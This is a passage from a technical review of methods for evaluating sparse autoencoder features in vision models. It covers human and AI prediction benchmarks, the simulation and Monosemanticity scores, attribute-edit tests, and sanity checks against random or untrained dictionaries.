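| Strongest + low | 67.3 | 69.4 |
| All three | 67.1 | 72.9 |

The differences in the first two rows are well within the noise, but the 5.8-point difference in the last row is nearly three standard errors. Low-activation images seem to improve the sentence as well as the display, since accuracy with the sentence rose from 62.9% to 67.3%. Also adding edited images did not improve accuracy with the sentence, while accuracy with the images rose by another 3.5 points.

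One sentence may be too short to describe everything the images show. Or the reader may have partly matched the test photographs to the examples by general resemblance, which they couldn't do with only a sentence. Either way, a researcher who publishes only a list of labels leaves out evidence that would help others predict what the features do.

Two common scores for descriptions were barely sensitive to the differences between the four kinds of evidence. The first, which measures how well CLIP matches the description to the image, stayed between 0.202 and 0.204. The second, which measures how well the region the description names overlaps the active one, stayed between 0.232 and 0.248. Gu and colleagues think the models behind these scores are unreliable on details as fine as a bird's markings.

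Scores from the smaller tests are not comparable with one another. On NABirds with DINOv3, the strongest examples with overlays scored 66.3% in the main benchmark, 70.6% in the outline test and 63.4% in the text test. The 7.2-point difference between the outline and text tests is twice the gap between contours and overlays. Low-activation images add 7.5 points within the text test, but comparing 72.1% for strongest and edited images in the outline test with 72.9% for all three types in the text test could suggest that they add less than a point.

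Using more features would make small tests like these more stable. In a pilot study, Colin and colleagues collected full data on 80 units and then simulated smaller designs. With 30 units and all their trials, the average varied by about 1.4 points from sample to sample. With all 80 units but only three trials on one image each, it varied by 2.8. With 1,000 pairs, testing one from each of 1,000 features would probably be better than testing five from each of 200.

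### Comparisons nobody has made

Gu and colleagues always showed whole photographs, so they did not test whether close-up patches help. The residual replacement study found patches helpful in early layers, but its evidence was readers' ratings. Gu and colleagues did test prediction, but with features from the second-to-last layer. A prediction test with early-layer features could compare the patch alone, the photograph alone and the two together. The patch would probably be enough for a corner detector and nearly useless for the forehead feature.

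It is also unknown whether the heatmap helps readers predict the feature. The outline test compared two ways of marking the active region but didn't include a version with no marking. The closest evidence from people is the earlier experiment on a convolutional network, in which blurring everything except the most important patch gave no clear improvement. That experiment tested individual neurons or channels, so it doesn't settle the question for SAE features.

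The same benchmark could easily test other displays. Readers could see random firings of the feature instead of the strongest ones, or attribution maps instead of activation heatmaps. They could also see a written label with the images, as in most published displays. A label might help readers notice the right detail, or it might stop them from looking further.

### People and AI models as readers

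No study yet seems to have varied the parts of an SAE feature display and tested the effect on human readers. Colin and colleagues gave every participant the same kind of display, so their results show that the whole display was useful, but not which part people relied on.

The best human evidence on individual parts of the display is still Borowski and colleagues' experiment on a convolutional network, in which showing more examples and including weak ones both tended to help. The test images came from the extremes of activation, and people do worse on less extreme images. Zimmermann and colleagues found that the units people predicted best on easy questions were not necessarily the ones they predicted best on harder questions. Similarly, the panel that helps most on easy questions might not help most on hard ones.

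An AI reader may predict a feature's activations as well as a person can. Chiaburu and colleagues asked 16 people and a language model to predict how strongly two vision features, one for branches and one for water, would respond to images. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.66 with the true activations for branches and 0.88 for water. People averaged 0.51 and 0.63, though individuals varied widely. However, the model worked from written captions of the images, and two features are far too few to show that people and models benefit from the same panels.

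People also get tired, and someone who has to label several hundred features may start skipping the extra panels, whereas GPT-5.6-Terra can examine every panel for thousands of features. Low-activation images could therefore help less in practice than on the benchmark, or the display may need to show only two or three of them.

### How much an accuracy of 75% explains

Suppose the reader either knows the answer to a question or guesses. If it knows a share $k$ of the answers, its accuracy is $p = k + (1-k)/2$, so

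$$k = 2p - 1$$

For NABirds with DINOv3, $k$ is about 26% with the text description, 33% with the strongest examples and 50% with all three kinds of images, so under this simple model a reader who sees all three kinds still guesses on about half the pairs.

These averages could come from very different dictionaries. The reader might predict half the features perfectly and the other half at chance, or every feature equally well. In the first case, a researcher would want to know which half a feature belongs to, but five pairs are too few to tell, because a reader who guesses gets at least four out of five right about 19% of the time.

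The reader may also have used cues unrelated to the explanation. If the stronger image in a pair tends to show a larger or sharper bird, a reader could beat 50% without any explanation. Borowski and colleagues included a condition without examples, in which participants scored close to chance, but Gu and colleagues did not. Giving the reader another feature's display would be an even better control. Any such cue would lower the estimates of $k$, but it would affect comparisons between displays less, because the reader has it with every display.

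The benchmark also leaves out some of the hardest features to read. Gu and colleagues excluded features that fire on more than 0.1% of images and features with more than 20% of their activation on the background. The second rule would remove most "Elsewhere" features and many that fire on storage tokens in the sky, whose heatmaps are the most misleading. Accuracy on a random sample of the whole dictionary could well be lower.

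The gap between the two images in each pair also makes the test easier. A reader who knows only that a feature responds to spots can pick a spotted bird over a plain one, but might do no better than chance when choosing between a bird with many spots and one with a few.

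## Whether a convincing display shows a real and correctly named feature

Gu and colleagues' benchmark measured how much each part of a display helps a reader, but all its displays came from trained SAEs, with none of meaningless features for comparison. Some researchers think that comparison has to come first, because people find patterns in almost any grid of pictures. They accept a label only if its score on new images beats a control.

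The case for doubting a convincing display is strong for grids of top examples. As Bolukbasi and colleagues suggested for text, the examples farthest along a direction tend to share a theme whether or not the model represents it. The reader then names the theme from those pictures, so the same pictures can hardly be used to test the name.

A reader can misname a real feature or name something that is only an artifact of the dictionary. Scores mostly test for the first mistake and controls for the second.

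### Predicting activations from a label

If a label is right, someone who has never seen the feature's display should be able to use it to predict where the feature fires. Researchers already score labels for language-model features this way. Chiaburu and colleagues adapted the procedure to images:

1. Divide each image into a 4 by 4 grid and average the feature's activations within each square. LLaVA 1.5, a model that describes images, writes a caption for the texture, shapes and colours in each square.
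2. Take the ten images with the highest average activation. Give a language model the captions and activations from five of them, with the activations rescaled to whole numbers from 0 to 10, and ask it for the common concept.
3. Give a language model that concept and the captions for ten other images, namely the remaining five top images and five random ones. It predicts the activation of all 160 squares.
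4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

With true activations $t_i$ and predictions $p_i$, the correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (t_i - \bar t)(p_i - \bar p)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (t_i - \bar t)^2 \, \sum_i (p_i - \bar p)^2}}$$

where the bars mark averages. Suppose the label is "gravel", the true activations of four squares are 8, 6, 2 and 0, and the model predicts 10, 4, 2 and 0. Both averages are 4. The deviations from the average are 4, 2, −2 and −4 for the true values and 6, 0, −2 and −4 for the predictions, so

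$$r = \frac{24 + 0 + 4 + 16}{\sqrt{40 \times 56}} \approx 0.93$$

Halving every prediction would leave $r$ at 0.93, because correlation does not depend on scale. The maximum $r$ is 1, and useless predictions give an $r$ of about 0.

In one of the paper's examples, the language model labeled feature 4762 as responding to leaves, grass and other green plants, and its predictions correlated fairly well with the true activations (0.76). But "background behind the bird" would fit the squares it had used to write the label at least as well as "green plants". One square of blue sky and clouds had an activation of 6, the same as a leaf and higher than a patch of grass, while a bird's wing had 3.

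A label can score well without being correct because half the test images are random. Suppose a feature's activation is 8 on half the squares of the five top images, 2 on the other half, and 0 everywhere in the random images. If the label identifies only the type of scene, the model might predict 5 for every square of the top images and 0 for the rest. The correlation is again 0.76, although the label doesn't distinguish the squares with activation 8 from those with activation 2. Calculating the correlation within each image would reveal the problem, and so would replacing the random images with near misses.

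The coarse grid can also obscure strong activations on single patches. Each square shows the average over about a dozen patches, so a corner detector that fires at 8 on just one of them shows up as about 0.7.

### Do people and the language model agree?

Chiaburu and colleagues checked the score against human judgement by giving people the same two tasks for the "branches" and "water" features. Of the 21 participants, they kept the 16 whose descriptions were specific enough to use. Participants looked at photographs instead of captions and used a simpler scale of 0, 1 and 2, but they still took 25 minutes on average to do both features.

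The feature did not fire on six of the 20 test images, so no correlation can be calculated for them. On the other 14, people and the language model tended to predict well on the same images, with a correlation of 0.62 between their scores (95% interval 0.13 to 0.87). The true agreement could therefore be anything from slight to very close. The interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the 14 images as independent when they come from only two features.

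As a control, shuffling the captions among the squares lowered the average score for 100 features from 0.354 to −0.014, so the score does depend on what the captions describe. But this control doesn't test whether a feature is real, since a random direction might also respond more to leaves than to birds, and its label would then pass the control too.

The averages for different SAEs ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. Low scores are hard to interpret because, as Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge, a poor caption, label or prediction can lower the score of a good feature.

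### Similar pictures under the wrong name

Another approach is to ignore the label and measure how alike a feature's images are. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* does this with the Monosemanticity Score. A separate vision model turns each image into a vector, and $s_{nm}$ is the similarity between the vectors of images $n$ and $m$. The feature's activations are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, giving $\tilde a_n$ for image $n$. The score is the average similarity over all pairs of different images, with each pair weighted by the product of its two activations:

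$$\mathrm{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n \ne m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n \ne m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m}$$

Suppose a feature fires on three of 100 photographs, at 1 and 0.8 on two gravel roads and at 0.1 on a cat. The roads have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.1 to the cat. The weights of the three pairs are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.08, and the score is $0.738/0.98 \approx 0.75$. The cat lowers the score by only about 0.15, because the feature fires on it so weakly.

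The researchers tested the score on 71 people recruited online. Each question showed two grids of 16 top images and asked which set "looks more similar and focused on the same thing". Three people answered each of the 1,000 questions, and the majority chose the higher-scoring grid 79.0% of the time. The majority's agreement with the score was 55.7%, little better than guessing, when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, and rose to 93.5% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9.

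This is good evidence that the score measures what people mean by a coherent grid. But nobody in the study wrote or judged a label, so the results provide no evidence that coherent grids lead to correct names.

Klotz and colleagues show how a coherent grid of images can have the wrong name. In COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, the four strongest images for the feature that best matched the annotation "sports ball" all showed tennis, but one had no visible ball. The feature seems to respond to tennis in general. In a set of bird photographs, the features that best matched "orange upperparts" responded to orange birds, but in three of the four top images the orange was on the underparts. Both grids would look convincing to a reader who had the label in mind, and the Monosemanticity Score would be the same whether the first feature was named "sports ball" or "tennis".

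The score also depends on the vision model that compares the images. For one SAE on the last layer of CLIP, the average score with DINOv2 was 0.19 for features and 0.01 for the original neurons. With a smaller CLIP model, the averages were 0.61 and 0.48. Features scored higher both times, but a score of 0.5 would be well above the feature average with DINOv2 and below it with the smaller CLIP model. Because the comparison uses whole images, it probably undervalues a feature that fires on the same small detail, such as an L-shaped corner, in very different scenes.

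### Metrics that don't agree

If several scores all measured interpretability, SAEs that did well on one should tend to do well on the others. Chiaburu and colleagues compared seven measures over 27 combinations of SAE, vision transformer and dataset. The measures were the simulation score, the Monosemanticity Score, reconstruction quality, sparsity, and three properties of the dictionary, such as how close to parallel its two most similar directions are.

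Only three of the 21 pairs of measures had a correlation stronger than 0.6 in either direction, and two of these had the opposite sign to what the researchers expected. For example, SAEs with fewer active features tended to have feature directions that were closer to parallel, although under the usual theory sparse features should point in clearly different directions. The simulation score did not correlate strongly with any other measure, including the Monosemanticity Score.

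Some of this disagreement may come from the SAEs and the calculations. In nine of the 27 combinations, about half of the 12,288 features were active on a typical patch, and in another nine about a fifth were, so most of these SAEs were hardly sparse. One measure was at its maximum of 1 in nearly every combination, so it varied too little to correlate strongly with anything.

A more specific problem with the Monosemanticity Score is that Chiaburu and colleagues divide by the number of image pairs instead of the total weight. The original paper prints the same formula, but it also reports scores close to 1, which are possible only if the calculation divided by the total weight. In the gravel example, 100 photographs make 4,950 pairs, and dividing by that number turns 0.75 into 0.00015. Features then score lower just because they fire rarely. This probably explains why Chiaburu and colleagues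 found very low scores, and why the original DINOv2 neurons, which are rarely zero, beat SAE features on this measure but not on the simulation score.

The general warning still seems right. A good result on one measure doesn't make the others unnecessary, because they assess different things. Reconstruction quality concerns the whole dictionary, the Monosemanticity Score concerns the pictures, and the simulation score concerns the label.

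### Changing one attribute at a time

Klotz and colleagues match features to annotated attributes, such as "striped breast", which lets researchers score a feature's label against the annotations. Their SAEs work on whole-image vectors, so the results apply to labels and grids but not to heatmaps.

The matching procedure always returns a best match, even when no good one exists. For "purple underparts", which few birds in the dataset have, none of the four top images showed the attribute. Chance matches also become more likely as the dictionary grows. If a meaningless feature has a 0.1% chance of matching an attribute fairly well, a dictionary of 128 such features has a 12% chance of containing at least one match, and a dictionary of 4,096 has a 98% chance. The researchers therefore subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size.

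A match can still reflect things that often occur together, such as balls and tennis. The test for this uses pairs of pictures, made with an image editor, that differ in one attribute. In the 2,933 bird pairs, a solid breast might become spotted while the bird, pose and background stay the same. In the 2,534 COCO pairs, one kind of object disappears from the scene. People checked every COCO pair, but only the bird pairs that an automatic classifier had flagged. A later check suggests about one in ten of the remaining bird pairs is faulty.

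The score, called TAPAScore, is the average change for the attribute added minus the average change for the attribute removed:

$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

Suppose that in each of 100 image pairs, an edit turns a solid breast into a spotted one. The features matched to "spotted" switch on in 60 pairs and off in 10, so $\Delta_{\text{add}} = 0.5$. Those matched to "solid" switch off in 40 and on in 10, so $\Delta_{\text{rem}} = -0.3$. The score is 0.8 out of a possible 2. For COCO, where the edits only remove objects, the maximum is 1.

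Features matched to attributes that the edit should not have changed also switched on or off in about 12% of cases for COCO and 21% for birds. Klotz and colleagues consider these rates low. The rate for birds seems rather high, although the faulty edits may account for some of it.

They then compared trained SAEs with an untrained one and with random activations. Their matching score was clearly lower in both controls, and TAPAScore fell almost to zero. The other measures they tried were worse at separating trained SAEs from the controls. The Monosemanticity Score, averaged over all features, barely distinguished the three conditions. A second measure of monosemanticity failed on birds but not on COCO. A measure of how well the SAE preserves each image's neighbours was higher for the untrained SAE than for trained ones.

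The Monosemanticity Score result supports the sceptics' basic point, because the images that activate a feature are apparently about as similar to each other in an untrained dictionary as in a trained one. The test is somewhat unfair to the score, though, since its inventors meant it for judging individual features, and an average can hide a minority of very good ones.

### When larger dictionaries match better and respond worse

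Klotz and colleagues also varied the dictionary size from 128 to 4,096 features. With TopK SAEs trained on CLIP's vectors for birds, the matching score rose until the dictionary had 2,048 features, while TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. On COCO, the matching score rose up to about 512 to 1,024 features and then levelled off. TAPAScore improved over the same range but then declined for three of the four kinds of SAE.

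A label can fit the annotations better and still be a worse description of what the feature responds to. Across all the SAEs, the scores for these two qualities were positively correlated on birds, but on COCO the correlation was close to zero for groups of features and negative for single features.

Matryoshka SAEs did not always follow this trend. They responded best at 2,048 features on COCO and, with DINOv2, at the largest sizes on the bird edits. The declines were generally milder with DINOv2 than with CLIP. Some of the bird results may also reflect the amount of data more than dictionary size, because two kinds of SAE became worse at reconstructing new bird images as they grew, a sign of overfitting. All these dictionaries have far fewer than the 24,576 features that Stevens and colleagues use, so extending the trend that far would be risky.

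### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether SAEs need to learn their features to score well. They trained SAEs on language models and kept one part of each at or near its random starting values. A frozen decoder keeps its random directions throughout training. A soft-frozen decoder can change, but each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start. A frozen encoder keeps the random patterns that decide which inputs activate each feature, so training can adjust only the threshold and the decoder.

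These are the results for one type of SAE on a middle layer of Gemma 2, a small language model:

| Version | Variance explained | Finding a concept | Editing a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

"Finding a concept" measures how accurately the single best feature predicts a property such as the sentiment of a text, where guessing would score 0.5. "Editing a fact" measures whether changing the features alters one fact about, say, a city without changing other facts about it.

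The researchers also had a language model label each feature from its top examples, then use the label to predict which of 100 texts activate it. The best baseline scored 0.87, against 0.90 for the fully trained SAE.

That near-tie has limited bearing on displays, because a feature's display depends on its encoder, and the best baseline had an ordinary trained one. Its decoder wasn't very random either, since the constraint left it plenty of room to learn. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with some other direction the SAE needs, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. By comparison, two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

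The frozen encoder is the right comparison for a display, because its top examples come from random directions. From those examples, a language model could still write fairly predictive labels, scoring above 0.7, for about 30% of the encoder's features. The trained SAE did far better, with an average score of 0.90. But some of the frozen encoder's labels were quite abstract, and a reader who saw only the displays for those 30% would have little reason to suspect them.

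Korznikov and colleagues also made a small comparison on images. They took trained SAEs for four layers of CLIP from the Prisma toolkit, made untrained copies with random weights, and displayed images at four levels of activation for rarely firing features. At layers 3 and 9, some trained features were clearly more coherent than the random ones. At layers 5 and 7, many trained features were ambiguous and did not always differ clearly from the random ones. Nobody rated these displays blind, so the comparison gives only a rough impression.

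### Features of a network that has learned nothing

A second kind of control is to train the SAE normally on a randomised model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They labelled 100 features from each SAE and measured how well a language model could use the labels to recognise the words that activate each feature.

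In many settings, features from random models scored about as well as features from trained ones, especially for the larger models. Scores fell to around chance only when the researchers replaced every word with fresh random noise, so the same word never had the same vector twice.

The labels for the random models may still have been accurate. A random network turns the same word into similar vectors each time, so an SAE can find a feature for that word, and "fires on this word" describes it correctly. Heap and colleagues found that features of random models tended to fire on one or a few distinct words at every depth. In trained models, features in later layers fired on a wider range of words, as expected if those layers represent more abstract things.

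An SAE trained on a vision transformer with random weights could well find features for blue or for stripes, because the transformer still gives blue patches and striped patches different vectors. The features' displays would be coherent and their labels correct, even though the transformer had learned nothing. A clear display of a simple colour or texture is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned anything. A clear display of animals' foreheads is better evidence, because it's hard to see how a random network would group foreheads of different colours and textures.

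### What defenders of SAEs can reply

Korznikov and colleagues' fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance than the random baselines in all 30 comparisons. They were also significantly better at finding a concept in 21 of 30 comparisons and at editing facts in 20 of 30, with only three training runs per version. Heap and colleagues note that earlier work on a one-layer language model and on models of chess games also distinguished trained networks from random ones.

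Defenders may also say that SAEs learn concepts through groups of features, so judging them one at a time is unfair. Korznikov and colleagues answer that people label and edit individual features, and that trained SAEs beat the best baselines by only 3% to 8% even when a test could use the five best features together. The objection also does little to defend displays, because a display shows one feature, and its label is still wrong or incomplete if only groups have meanings.

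More direct evidence shows that the features themselves can be wrong. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial data from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. Three of four types of SAE recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions while explaining 71% of the variance. TopK SAEs recovered 43%, and almost all the directions when every direction was equally common. The missed directions were mostly rare. Features in real networks may be easier or harder to recover, but good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that a dictionary contains the right ones.

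Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". That seems fair, since SAE features in vision scored clearly higher than neurons in the residual replacement study's blind ratings. But neurons are a weak baseline, and with little extra work the raters could also have scored features from an untrained SAE and from an SAE trained on a vision transformer with random weights.

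Such controls can also set a pass mark for individual labels. Suppose a researcher labels and scores 200 features from an untrained SAE, and only 5% score above 0.6. The researcher then does the same for 1,000 features from the trained SAE, and 600 pass that mark. If all 1,000 were no better than the untrained features, about 50 would pass, so chance accounts for at most about 8% of the 600. If only 80 had passed, chance could account for more than half of them, even if their displays looked convincing.
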